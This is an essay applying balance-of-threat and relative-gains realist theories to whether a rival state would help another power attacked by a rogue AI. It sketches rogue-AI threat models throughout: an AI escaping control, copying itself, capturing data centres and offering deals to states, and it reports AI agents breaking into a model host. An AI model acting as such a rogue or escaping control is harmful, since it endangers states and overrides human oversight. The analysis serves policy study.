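# Balance-of-threat and relative-gains theories of whether rivals would unite against a rogue AI

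## The question and the terms it needs

Balance-of-threat theory and relative-gains theory are accounts of how states treat one another. Both come from realism, a school of international relations whose members see states as the main actors in world politics and security as their main concern. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed balance-of-threat theory in 1985. He argued that states ally against whichever actor threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. Relative-gains theory owes most to Joseph Grieco, also an American political scientist. He argued in 1988 that a state watches the gap between itself and its rivals, and may refuse a bargain that would make it better off if the bargain would help a rival more. A realist can hold both views on many questions, but they conflict in a case that neither man had in mind, where an AI system that nobody controls attacks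 one of two rival powers and the other has to decide what to do.

Call the two powers A and B. They are of roughly equal strength, both have large AI industries, and each suspects the other of wanting the upper hand. A rogue AI attacks A. It gets into the systems that run A's electricity grid and banks, and copies of it keep turning up on machines that A's engineers thought they had cleaned. It has not touched B. B's leaders can see that A is in trouble, and they have four options:

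1. Help A. B could pass on what it knows about the rogue's methods, shut down machines on its own soil that the rogue is using, or lend engineers and computing power. A promise not to press A on other matters during the emergency would also count.
2. Stand aside. B tightens the defences of its own networks, expresses its regret, and sends nothing.
3. Exploit A's weakness. B moves on a disputed territory, or steals secrets while A's security staff are busy elsewhere.
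4. Deal with the rogue. B offers it something it can use, such as computing power or freedom from pursuit, in return for safety or a share of what it takes from A.

Balance-of-threat theory predicts that B will help if it sees the rogue as more dangerous than A. Relative-gains reasoning predicts that B will stand aside, since A's losses improve B's position without harming B, and it also gives B a motive to exploit A's weakness. Neither theory fits a deal with the rogue well. According to Wikipedia's *Balance of threat*, Walt expects very weak states to side with a rising threat to protect themselves, but B is not weak. If B cared only about its position relative to A, it might accept the rogue's offer, provided it had some reason to believe the rogue would keep its side of the deal. Walt and Grieco wrote about states, so matching these options to their theories is an inference from their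 work, not a claim either of them made.

The political scientist Nathan Sears reasoned that a threat to humanity's existence is a threat to every state's, because no state can outlive humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, accepts this but argues that states will not necessarily act on it, because a government may judge that removing the danger to humanity exposes it to a likelier danger of its own. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B's advisers estimate a 5% chance that the rogue AI will destroy B if B does nothing. They think B's help would remove this danger completely, but that a rescued A would then have a 20% chance of subduing B. A government that wanted only to survive would not help at these odds, but it would if the first figure were 30%.

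Walt's theory gives the same two answers, because with the first set of numbers A is the greater threat. So the two theories disagree only where the rogue is plainly the worse danger but A's recovery would lower B's standing. B also has practical reasons to worry about its standing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists risks of joint safety research, including that a state may have to disclose sensitive information and that its rival may use the results to improve its own strategic capabilities. The paper concerns planned research, but engineers working side by side in an emergency would presumably reveal at least as much.

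### Anarchy, and three ways of meeting a danger

Realists start from a condition they call anarchy, in which no authority above states has the power to protect them from one another or make them keep their promises. The word does not mean disorder here. An interviewee in the Fletcher Security Review described the resulting problem as how to be secure with "no government or agency to protect states from each other". If a burglar breaks into a house, the neighbours can call the police, but a state under attack has no police to call. The United Nations Security Council is the nearest thing to a police force, and any one of its five permanent members can veto its resolutions.

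A realist can argue in either direction from this starting point, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains both arguments. It says that states without a central authority over them cannot count on help from others and therefore try to preserve their relative power. It also says that a state which loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority endangers all states. The second point gives B a reason to help A, while the first gives it a reason to wonder what A will do with its strength afterwards.

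Realists say that a state balances against a dangerous actor when it joins others against that actor or arms itself. Britain, France and Russia, for example, had been colonial rivals for decades when they drew together against Germany in the years before 1914. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, uses the term internal balancing for a state that builds up its own capabilities instead of looking for allies. Only joining others amounts to uniting. If B responds to the attack only by strengthening its own networks, it has balanced against the rogue but has not helped A.

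Bandwagoning is siding with the dangerous actor, either to be spared or to share its gains. Italy did this in June 1940, when it declared war on France after the German army had nearly beaten the French. Realists have long disagreed about whether states bandwagon often. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), framed the dispute as whether states ally more often with the weaker or the stronger side in a conflict, and called the answer critical to grand strategy. His title refers to greed, the motive that is easier to overlook. In the AI case, making a deal with the rogue AI is bandwagoning.

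A state that passes the buck wants the threat stopped but leaves the work of stopping it to others. For most of the 1930s Britain planned to send only a very small army to the Continent and relied on France to hold Germany on land. B can pass the buck to A, since A is already fighting the rogue and has no choice.

This makes B's second option hard to interpret. A government that stands aside may be passing the buck, or it may welcome the damage to its rival, and at first both look the same. The difference should show if A starts to lose. A buck-passing B would then have nobody left to carry the burden and ought to step in, whereas a B that welcomed the damage would have less reason to.

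### What counts as a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues harmful ends outside the control of any government, firm or person. "Pursues" here means that the system keeps working towards a result and finds ways round obstacles, whether or not it is conscious or feels hatred. The end may be mundane, such as completing an assigned task by means that the operators forbade.

Two other kinds of attack can look much the same to the victim, but they have people behind them whom the victim can threaten or arrest, and a rogue AI does not. If a government orders an AI system to wreck A's grid, the system is a weapon and A's enemy is that government, which A can threaten or bargain with. If a gang uses an AI model to write malicious software, the model is a criminal's tool, and A can hope to end the attack by arresting the gang or cutting off its access to the model.

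Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish between rival states, "rogue actors" and AI systems that escape control, though the term "rogue actors" can mislead because they use it for people, chiefly terrorists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor and argues that existing security doctrine overlooks it, because defence planners have prepared for hostile states and hostile human groups.

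The boundaries are not always clear. A military system might begin an operation under orders and then ignore the order to stop. Somebody might release a system deliberately and lose all control of it an hour later. In both cases, it is sensible to draw the line at the moment when the people who started the attack can no longer end it. A may also need weeks to find out which kind of attack it is facing, and may well suspect B first. The problem of working out who or what carried out an attack, and whether anyone ordered it, is called attribution.

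### The belief that an outside enemy unites humanity

Many people would find B's choice easy because they think human beings would forget their quarrels if they faced an inhuman enemy. Ronald Reagan gave this belief its best-known form before the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987. He said that perhaps people needed "some outside, universal threat" to recognise their common bond, and that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. In remarks of December 1985, he had recalled telling the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private how much easier their talks would be if another species threatened the planet (Reagan Foundation, 1985).

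The line is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In the full text at the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan next asks whether an alien force is not already among us, by which he means war. He was pleading for peace, not predicting how governments behave. Earlier in the speech, he had told the Soviet Union to get out of Afghanistan and complained about its conduct over the Persian Gulf.

Walt has lent the belief some support in a comment about a film. Slate quotes him choosing *Independence Day*, the 1996 film in which the world's armed forces join to defeat alien spaceships, for a list of films because it is "balance-of-power theory in action". A later list, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Movies Worth Watching About UFOs*, suggests that the film's message of unity may sound naive in an age of great-power competition. The forum post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump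 the rights of weaker countries?* asks whether an AI with general abilities and the wrong goals is the alien threat Reagan imagined. It also raises the concern that strong powers would secure one another's cooperation by overriding the rights of weaker countries.

A simpler difficulty is that Reagan's threat was universal, and the spaceships in the film attack cities around the world at the same time. The popular thought experiment therefore leaves out the case that makes B's decision hard, in which a rogue AI strikes only A and B has something to gain by waiting.

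Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, applied realism and competing theories to a non-human enemy well before the current interest in AI. In *Theories of International Politics and Zombies* (2011, new edition 2022), he considers what each school of international relations would predict if zombies attacked the living. His realists do not foresee a grand alliance. In a passage at Opinio Juris' *Dan Drezner Provides the Quote of the Day* (2011), they conclude that human and zombie states differ little, since both crave something scarce. Reason's review, *In the Long Run, Are We All Undead?*, highlights his example of the besieged house in *Night of the Living Dead*, where the people inside can barely cooperate although they face the same monsters.

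All of B's unhelpful options appear in this literature. In Drezner's earlier magazine article, quoted in Harvard Political Review's *Zombie IR*, states use the undead as a pretext to settle old scores. China might occupy Taiwan, for example, and Russia might intervene in neighbouring countries. In another extract, at The Dish's *Toward An International Relations Theory Of Zombies* (2010), realism predicts that the living and the undead will eventually leave each other alone, which is a deal with the attacker. *Perceptions and Misperceptions and Zombies* (2010), a blog post written after one of Drezner's talks, adds buck-passing by great powers that wait for the strongest state to act. It also points out that a state can withhold protection from a particular country by not sending the Marines. Realism has therefore produced both Walt's prediction of an alliance against aliens and Drezner's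 predictions of opportunism and truces in a zombie attack.

The book is not a reliable forecast. It is satire as well as a textbook, as Stephanie Lawson (2011) recognised in her review, and its enemy differs from a rogue AI in ways that affect the answer. Drezner expects a plague of zombies to hurt the poorest and weakest countries most, so it would not single out one of two great rivals. His zombies also mostly cannot negotiate, whereas an AI system that writes fluent prose can send B an offer.

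The question had become practical by late 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither event left one government watching a rogue AI cripple its rival, but officials on both sides now have to decide what to send through such a channel, how much technical detail to include and how quickly to send it. A full and early warning would help the other side's defenders, but it would also show them what the sender can detect.

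## Balance-of-threat theory and what it predicts

Walt developed his theory to correct that of his teacher, Kenneth Waltz, who held that states balance against power. Waltz wrote that secondary states "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them" (quoted in Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation*, 1988). This rule has the odd implication that B should not help A against the rogue AI as long as A is stronger than the AI, because A is then the greater danger. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt argued that governments also ask who is likely to attack them, and with what. He tested the argument at length in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987).

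Power alone does not explain the great coalitions of the twentieth century. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production, according to figures in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, while Germany and Austria had 19.2%. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, Germany's opponents had 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. If states simply joined the weaker side, some of these countries should have sided with Germany. Walt argues that Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its stronger opponents. Similarly, Western Europe allied with the United States in the Cold War, even though in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%.

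Walt expects states to balance because the alternative is riskier, as he argues in a passage of the 1985 article quoted in the blog post *Walt* (2008). A state that fails to curb a potential hegemon (a power that could dominate all the others) may later find that nobody can stop the hegemon. If the state allies with the hegemon instead, it has to trust in the hegemon's "continued benevolence". In B's case, that would mean trusting in the benevolence of a system that nobody controls.

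### What makes an actor threatening

Walt named four sources of threat:

- Aggregate power is the total of a state's resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- Proximity matters because a state can attack a neighbour more easily than a distant country.
- Offensive capability is the part of a state's power that it can use to attack others.
- Perceived intentions are what other governments believe the state wants to do.

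The Cold War shows how the four factors work together. Slantchev (2001), in a review of *The Origins of Alliances*, reports Walt's view that the Soviet Union drove other countries towards the United States because it was large, bordered many of the states it might threaten, had an offensive military doctrine and supported world revolution. The United States had an ocean on either side and fairly good relations with its two neighbours.

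Threatened states do not always balance. Walt expects a state to bandwagon if it is too weak to add much to a coalition but could still suffer the aggressor's revenge, if it has no allies available, or if the outcome of the war already looks certain. Slantchev adds that states bandwagon in the hope that the threatening power will moderate its aims. Conversely, Walt hypothesizes that unalterably aggressive states should provoke balancing, according to *Stephen M. Walt. 1987. The Origins of Alliances* (2010), a blogger's notes on the book's second chapter.

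When the attack begins, B meets none of the conditions for bandwagoning. B is strong, A is available as an ally, and nobody knows who will win. But if A began to collapse, B would be losing its only partner of comparable strength and might conclude that the rogue had already won. Walt's theory therefore predicts that B is more likely to make a deal with the rogue late in the crisis than at the start.

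### The evidence from two regions

For his book, Walt studied Middle Eastern diplomacy from 1955 to 1979 and compared five explanations of why states ally: to balance against a threat, to bandwagon with it, or because of shared ideology, aid, or one state's influence inside the other's political system. According to Slantchev, Walt found that external threats caused alliances more often than anything else and that states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. Ideology had a modest effect, while aid and political influence did little by themselves.

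Some of Egypt's neighbours switched alliances in the 1950s when their view of the greatest threat changed. In 1955, Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance through which Iraq hoped to lead the region, and they joined Egypt against it. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was so successful that his neighbours came to see him as a greater threat than Iraq. Saudi Arabia and Jordan then left him and aligned with Iraq in 1957.

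A second episode bears more directly on B's decision. The Arab governments had a common enemy in Israel for two decades before they formed an effective alliance against it in 1973. Slantchev links the delay to Egypt's attempt to dominate the Arab world, which ended with Nasser's death in 1970, clearing the way for cooperation. Until then, fear of Egypt, the strongest of these states, had kept them from uniting.

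Walt's 1988 article examined the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and concluded that balance-of-threat theory explained their choices better than balance-of-power theory or bandwagoning. Pakistan took American arms in the 1950s and then drew close to communist China. These choices were consistent in that both partners helped it against India, whose hostility President Ayub Khan called "the crux of the problem". Iran's government moved against Soviet-backed separatists in late 1946 although the United States had offered it little concrete help, so at least one fairly weak state balanced without a firm promise of support.

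Four countries are a small sample, and Walt had to judge from the diplomatic record what each government feared. *Unity in Action*, a statistical study of Middle Eastern alignments, argues that problems in Walt's thinking about threat led him to overstate how useful balancing and bandwagoning are as categories. Most of the states he studied were also regional powers that could look to a superpower for protection, but B has no such protector. Statistical tests of balancing among great powers are closer to B's situation.

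The 1930s are the best-known counterexample. *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), a review essay on alliance theory, argues that the decade's diplomacy does not support Walt's claim that balancing predominates, though it grants that the decade was hardly typical. Walt counts the Nazi–Soviet Pact as bandwagoning. He defends his theory in the case of the Western democracies by arguing that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this defence convincing. If Walt is right, his theory allows for a long delay in balancing whenever an aggressor's aims are unclear.

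### How a rogue AI would look to B

A rogue AI has no population, territory or armed forces, so B's analysts would have to judge its power by estimating how much computing power it controls, how many copies of it are running, how much money it has stolen and how many people it can pay or deceive into working for it. A would probably be far ahead on all of these measures on the first day, but its lead could shrink quickly, because any data centre the rogue captured from A would move computing power from A to the rogue. B's leaders should therefore consider what the rogue would have if it beat A, as well as what it has now.

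Proximity is harder to apply to a rogue AI because Walt meant geographic proximity. He cites the Shah of Iran, who told American officials during the Second World War that the United States was an especially valuable ally because it had "no contiguous frontiers" with his country and no selfish ends there. A program that moves through networks can reach a server on another continent about as easily as one next door, so B can infer very little from physical distance. The nearest equivalent is the number of routes into A's systems that also lead into B's. If the banks of both countries run the same software and rent space from the same cloud companies, the rogue is effectively close to B. It is further away if B has spent years replacing foreign software and can cut its international connections.

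B has some control over this kind of distance, unlike the location of a land border. It could disconnect some of its networks for a month and accept the economic damage. A government that expected this to work would feel less threatened and, on Walt's theory, have less reason to help A.

B's best evidence about the rogue's offensive capability is its attack on A. If A's defences resemble B's, a program that can shut down A's electricity grid can probably shut down B's too. This inference is much weaker if the rogue got in through a fault peculiar to A, such as a badly secured test system at one of its AI companies. B may have to rely on A's investigators to learn how the rogue got in, and A has a motive to make the danger look general. Governments have played up threats to win help before. *Testing theories of alliance formation* quotes a French official at the World Bank who, early in the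 Cold War, wanted to keep up an "indispensable Communist scare" because it brought American help.

The rogue's intentions would be the hardest thing for B to judge, because the rogue would have attacked A and left B alone. Its goal might concern only A, for instance if it began as a system working on a task inside one of A's companies. Or it might have started with A because those machines were within reach, in which case B could be next. It might also be avoiding B so that it doesn't have to fight two powers at once. These cases would look the same to B in the first weeks. B would learn more from finding dormant copies on its own networks, or signs that the rogue had mapped its grid, than from any assurance the rogue gave.

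A rogue AI that left B alone could prolong confusion about the AI's aims, much as confusion about Hitler's aims, by Walt's account, delayed the response to him. B might then join the defence only after the AI had attacked it, when A might have little left to contribute.

### When B fears A more than the rogue

B also has to judge A by the same four measures. A has a large economy and powerful armed forces, and B has watched it for decades. Schweller describes the level of threat in Walt's theory as the product of the four components. Walt gives them no units and presumably did not intend anyone to multiply them literally, but a calculation with invented scores from 1 to 5 shows how easily the ranking can change.

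| Component | A | Rogue, if B shares A's software | Rogue, if B can disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Proximity | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Offensive capability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Perceived intentions | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Product | 120 | 160 | 80 |

Walt's theory predicts that B will join A if B shares A's software, because the rogue is then the greater threat. If B can disconnect, A is the greater threat and the theory predicts no alliance with A, even though the rogue is equally hostile and A behaves the same way in both cases.

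Walt also requires a clear gap between the dangers. *Alliances, balance, and stability* quotes him as writing that an imbalance of threat occurs when the most threatening side is "significantly more dangerous" than the next. He does not say how large a difference is significant. If the scores were 160 and 120, B's ministers could reasonably disagree about whether the gap was large enough.

B's ranking of the two threats also determines whether its actions count as balancing or bandwagoning. Steven David, a political scientist whose work Schweller summarises, argues that insecure leaders in the Third World appease their secondary adversaries to concentrate on the main one. If we extend his idea to B, it should make concessions to A if it fears the rogue most. But if B fears A most, it might offer computing power to keep the rogue quiet. This deal would look like bandwagoning with the rogue,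 although B's leaders would regard it as balancing against A.

Even when B ranks the rogue as the greatest threat, it can remain A's rival. *Alliances, balance, and stability* notes that Walt later softened his sharp distinction between balancing and bandwagoning, and wrote that balancing against a potential threat "does not require unremitting hostility to it". So B could help A against the rogue while continuing to arm against A. Rivals can also support the same defender without working together or sharing anything with each other. After India's border war with China in 1962, the United States sent India $92 million worth of arms by 1965, and the Soviet Union sent $130 million worth by May 1964. B would find this harder, because the country that needs its help is A, its rival.

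### Why agreement on the threat may not be enough

Even if B's leaders decide that the rogue is clearly the worst danger they face, they may still wait. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) tries to explain why the European powers reacted so differently to Germany before the two world wars. Before 1914, they practiced chain-ganging, tying themselves so tightly to their allies that one country's war dragged in the rest. In August 1914, Russia launched a premature and disastrous offensive into East Prussia to draw German forces away from France. In the late 1930s, the powers passed the buck instead. Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire.

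Waltz had identified both errors as dangers of multipolarity, a system with three or more great powers, but his theory could not predict which one would occur. Christensen and Snyder added governments' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In 1914, most leaders expected quick, decisive victories. They thought an ally could be defeated within weeks without immediate help, so they committed themselves in advance and fought at full strength from the first day. By the late 1930s, the trench warfare of the First World War had convinced leaders that conquest was slow. They thought they could safely stand aside because the countries under attack would probably hold out, and even a victorious aggressor would end the war exhausted.

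These beliefs were almost exactly wrong both times. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, and attackers had much better chances in the late 1930s than most people supposed. Christensen and Snyder suggest that governments had drawn their expectations from the last major war, and that generals, who tend to favour offensives, had more influence over policy before 1914 than in the 1930s.

They also argue that ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union cannot fully explain the buck-passing, because republican France had allied with the Russian tsar before 1914. The lack of a Soviet–German border cannot fully explain it either, they argue, since Stalin kept passing the buck after he acquired one in September 1939. Still, they built their explanation around two cases whose outcomes they already knew, and they claim only that their short case histories make it plausible.

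Their argument implies that B will quickly help A against the rogue AI if it believes A could fall within days and leave B to face the AI alone, but will wait if it expects A's engineers to contain the attack. B's officials would probably base their expectations on ordinary cyberattacks, which countries have generally survived, so they may well overestimate how long A can hold out. The rogue AI also seems unlikely to exhaust itself, as B might hope. Unlike an army, which loses soldiers even when it wins, it can run more copies of itself as it takes over more machines.

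Waltz believed that passing the buck was not a problem when there were only two superpowers, because no smaller state could confront one superpower on behalf of the other. But B can pass the buck to A, so his argument does not reassure us about B.

### Can anyone measure threat in advance?

A common criticism of balance-of-threat theory is that it can become circular. If B helps A, a defender of the theory can say that B saw the rogue as the greater threat. If B stands aside, the defender can say that B feared A more. Used this way, the theory can explain either outcome afterward but can't predict which will happen. The problem is worst when the explanation relies on perceived intentions, because a historian who already knows which alliances a government made can easily find documents in which someone expressed the matching fear.

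In a note to his 1988 article, Walt accepts that the balance of threats would be hard to measure, but replies that the balance of power is hard to measure too. This is a fair answer to Waltz's followers, who also have to weigh armies against factories. But it does not answer the charge of circularity, because one can count factories without knowing who allied with whom. Walt's argument about the 1930s is a better model because it explains the change in British and French policy by what Hitler did, not by the alliances that followed.

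A researcher could treat B the same way by recording the evidence before B chose. This would include how much software B shares with A, whether B has found the rogue on its own networks, how long its experts expect A to hold out, and what its leaders said about both dangers before the attack. Some evidence of the last kind already exists, since Chinese officials have named American AI models as a threat. If the record showed that B feared the rogue far more than it feared A and doubted that A could stop it, and B still did nothing, Walt's prediction would have failed.

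## Relative-gains theory and when a rival's loss counts as a gain

Relative-gains theory gives B a reason to do nothing even when B regards the rogue as dangerous. The theory starts from Waltz's remark in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states, offered a chance to cooperate for mutual gain, have to ask who will gain more. If two states divide a gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use the difference to damage or destroy the other.

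Grieco turned this remark into an argument against liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions can help states cooperate despite anarchy and that the main obstacle was cheating. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) argued that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. In Grieco's account, states worry about cheating, but they also worry that a partner who keeps every promise will come out of the agreement stronger. He called such states "defensive positionalists" because their main aim is to stop others from improving their relative position. On this view, B might refuse to help even if it believed everything A promised.

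### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the idea as a formula for how a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, the sensitivity coefficient, is the weight the state gives to the gap between them. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 10 to one state and 20 to its partner. At k = 0.5, the first state values the agreement at 5. At k = 1 the value is zero, and at k = 2 it is −10, so the state would prefer no agreement.

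Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, but it can vary by partner. According to The Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists expect relative gains to matter more when a state faces a powerful and antagonistic rival. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, argues that states become more sensitive to gaps as their power becomes more equal, because a state that is barely ahead may see a勝 small gain by its partner as a threat, while a state far ahead can allow it. He expects sensitivity to rise further when events are too unpredictable for states to form stable expectations of each other. B's k should therefore be high, since A and B are roughly equal and a rogue AI attack would be among the least predictable of events.

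### From gains to losses

Grieco was writing about agreements that benefit both sides. Applying his formula to an attack that harms both is an inference from his work, and he did not draw it himself. Suppose the rogue costs A an amount hA and B an amount hB. B's payoff is then −hB and A's is −hA, and the formula becomes:

U = −hB − k(hB − hA) = k × hA − (1 + k) × hB

B comes out ahead if U is above zero, which happens when:

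hA/hB > (1 + k)/k

| k | A must lose more than | If A loses $100 billion, B comes out ahead by losing less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times B's loss | $50 billion |
| 0.5 | 3 times B's loss | $33 billion |
| 0.25 | 5 times B's loss | $20 billion |

However large k becomes, the required ratio of A's loss to B's never falls to 1, so B never welcomes an attack that hurts it as much as it hurts A. But if B loses nothing, any damage to A counts as a gain, even when k is tiny. B would rarely lose nothing, even if the rogue has attacked only A, because hB has to include exports that A can no longer pay for, the cost of securing B's own networks, and an allowance for the chance that the rogue attacks B next. If these come to $25 billion and A has lost $100 billion, A's loss is four times B's. B then counts the attack as a net gain at k = 1 and k = 0.5 but not at k = 0.25.

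B may regret the attack and still refuse to help A, because that decision depends on what its help would change. By the same formula, B will help if doing so saves A less than (1 + k)/k times what it saves B after expenses. Suppose k is 0.25 and the attack has cost A $100 billion and B $30 billion. The formula puts the attack at −12.5 for B, so B's leaders sincerely wish it had never happened. Sending engineers would save A another $60 billion and B $10 billion. The value of helping is 10 − 0.25 × 50, or −2.5, so B doesn't help. Expressions of regret from B's government would therefore be little guide to whether it will help.

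Lieshout criticises Grieco for neglecting what happens to a state if it does not cooperate. For example, a state may hate that its ally will gain far more than it does from an alliance, but it will still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The formula gives the same answer if survival counts as a gain. If the rogue is certain to destroy both powers unless they cooperate, cooperation saves everything each of them has. Their gains are then about equal, so B helps at any value of k.

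### Whether Grieco's theory supports the extension

Grieco's wording only partly supports the extension. In the passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco says that gaps in a state's favour add to its utility, which makes a rival's loss a gain, as the extension requires. But he also says that gaps in the partner's favour count against it "more importantly", whereas a formula with a single k gives both kinds of gap equal weight. Moreover, a defensive positionalist wants to stop others from advancing, and a power whose electricity grid is failing is not advancing, so such a state would seem to have no particular reason to welcome the failure.

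Lieshout shows that the formula can contradict the theory even when it is applied to gains. In his example, an agreement brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, a state declines if its partner gains more, so it should decline here. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. It would decline only if k were above about 0.71. Grieco introduced k to show why cooperation is difficult, but here it makes cooperation easier than the verbal rule does. Lieshout concludes that the formula does not adequately represent the realist view.

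A reader can accept the example and still prefer the formula, because the verbal rule is so strict that a government following it would reject a very large gain if its partner stood to gain slightly more. But the example shows that Grieco's theory differs from his formula, so a result derived from the formula does not necessarily follow from the theory.

A version closer to the theory would penalise B only when A is ahead. Economists who study how people divide money already treat being behind and being ahead separately. *Distribution*, a chapter of notes on behavioural economics, describes the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which people dislike having less than others and may also dislike having more. For states, the one-sided version would subtract k times A's lead from B's own strength, and nothing if B is level or ahead. To see the difference, suppose k is 0.5 and the attack reduces A's strength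 by 60 and B's by 5.

| Strength before the attack | Value of the attack to B under Grieco's formula | Value to B if only A's lead counts |
|---|---|---|
| B 100, A 120 | +22.5 | +5 |
| B 100, A 100 | +22.5 | −5 |
| B 120, A 100 | +22.5 | −5 |

Grieco's formula does not account for who was ahead before the attack, so a leader gains as much from its rival's loss as a laggard does. In the one-sided version, if B is the leader, it gains nothing from the attack on A and bears its own loss of 5. It can safely help A as long as A does not recover enough to overtake it. If B is the laggard, it gains until A has fallen to its level, and gains nothing from further damage. B would therefore hold back at first and become more willing to help as A's losses mounted.

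Because A and B are about equal, the one-sided version implies that B will not welcome the attack. But this assumes that B is content with equality, and John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Reckless States and Realism* that states in Waltz's theory aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals. If B feels safe only with a lead of 20, it will value the attack at +5, just like the laggard in the first row, even though the two powers started level.

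Waltz later wrote that states run risks if they have too much power as well as too little. If A collapsed, smaller countries might begin to fear B and combine against it. So a defensive B would want A a little weaker but would see no benefit in A's ruin. B's leaders would have to judge when A had been weakened enough, during a crisis and with poor information about how badly A was hurt.

### Mearsheimer's offensive variant

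Mearsheimer sets no such limit. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that a great power cannot know how much strength will keep it safe in the future, so it tries to get as much as it can. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2002), a review of the book in the magazine *America*, describes such a state's ultimate aim as being the hegemon. *The Best Defense*, a review in *The National Interest*, calls defensive realists satisficers, because their states stop once they have enough power, and offensive realists maximizers. Grieco's formula fits Mearsheimer's states better than Grieco's own, because a maximizer values every gain relative to its rival, whether it started behind or ahead.

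Mearsheimer lists two strategies for profiting from other countries' wars. In bloodletting, a state tries to make a war its rival is already fighting long and damaging. The United States did this in the 1980s by arming the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Senator Harry Truman had proposed something similar in 1941, when he suggested helping whichever side was losing the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. In bait-and-bleed, the state causes two rivals to fight a protracted war, according to *John Mearsheimer*, an online summary of his ideas. Catherine the Great, for instance, hoped to push Austria and Prussia into a war with revolutionary France so that she could act freely in Poland.

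B could practise bloodletting against A with little effort. It could leave the rogue's rented servers in B's territory running and blame slow courts, or tell A just enough about the rogue's methods to keep A from collapsing. Bait-and-bleed would be far more dangerous. B would have to steer the rogue towards A, perhaps by leaving descriptions of A's networks where the rogue would find them. If A found out, it would treat B as the attacker, and the rogue could use what it had learned against B.

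Bloodletting also assumes that both sides lose strength as they fight. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of power and the rogue has 10, so that B holds about 48% of the total. If the rogue destroys 40 of A's units, for example by wrecking electrical transformers, B's share rises to 59%. If it captures them instead, for example by taking over data centres, B's share stays at 48%, and B now faces a rogue with 50 units. Mearsheimer expects great powers to stop others from dominating as well as to seek dominance themselves, so even the states in his theory should turn against the rogue if they notice in time that it is growing at A's expense.

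### When relative position can be turned into force

Grieco and Mearsheimer say that states care about their relative position. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked when they would. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a state that has gained more than its rival may be able to use the advantage to attack. If states would lose little by fighting, each has to watch what the other gains. If they would lose so much that neither would attempt it, a state can accept an agreement that favours its rival, because the rival can do little with the extra strength.

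Powell's argument implies that k depends on a state's circumstances. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a blog post on his work, compares states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit however many competitors it has, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in. Similarly, a state's concern about relative gains depends on its security environment, such as whether attackers have the advantage over defenders. B's k therefore depends on what B could do to a weakened A and what a recovered A could do to B, so it makes little sense to treat a value such as 0.5 as part of B's national character.

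Powell (1996) argues that states gain nothing by using force when the existing division of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power, because the likely gains are smaller than the losses from fighting. An attack by a rogue AI could suddenly upset this match. Suppose rivals A and B each hold half of a disputed region worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to B. With equal forces, B has an even chance of winning the whole region, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to B, less than the 50 it already holds. If the AI's attack on A raises B's chance of winning to 80%, war is worth 80 − 20 = 60, and B is tempted to fight. If the war would instead do 40 worth of damage to B, it is worth only 80 − 40 = 40, and B leaves the region alone.

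With nuclear weapons, the damage from war would far exceed 40. If both powers have them and A's would still work after the attack, A's loss of banks and power stations gives B almost no advantage that it could exploit by force, so on Powell's argument B should care much less about its relative position. This would change if the rogue got into A's nuclear command systems, or if B's leaders believed that a lead in AI would soon allow one side to disarm the other. In the second case, they would care a great deal about how many of A's data centres survived. If they thought that AI mainly brought income and prestige, they could let A recover with fewer misgivings.

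In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it leaves out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One can imagine that B's government, even if it never expects a war, might want to stay ahead because its voters expect it to, or because third countries choose their suppliers and allies based on who is winning.

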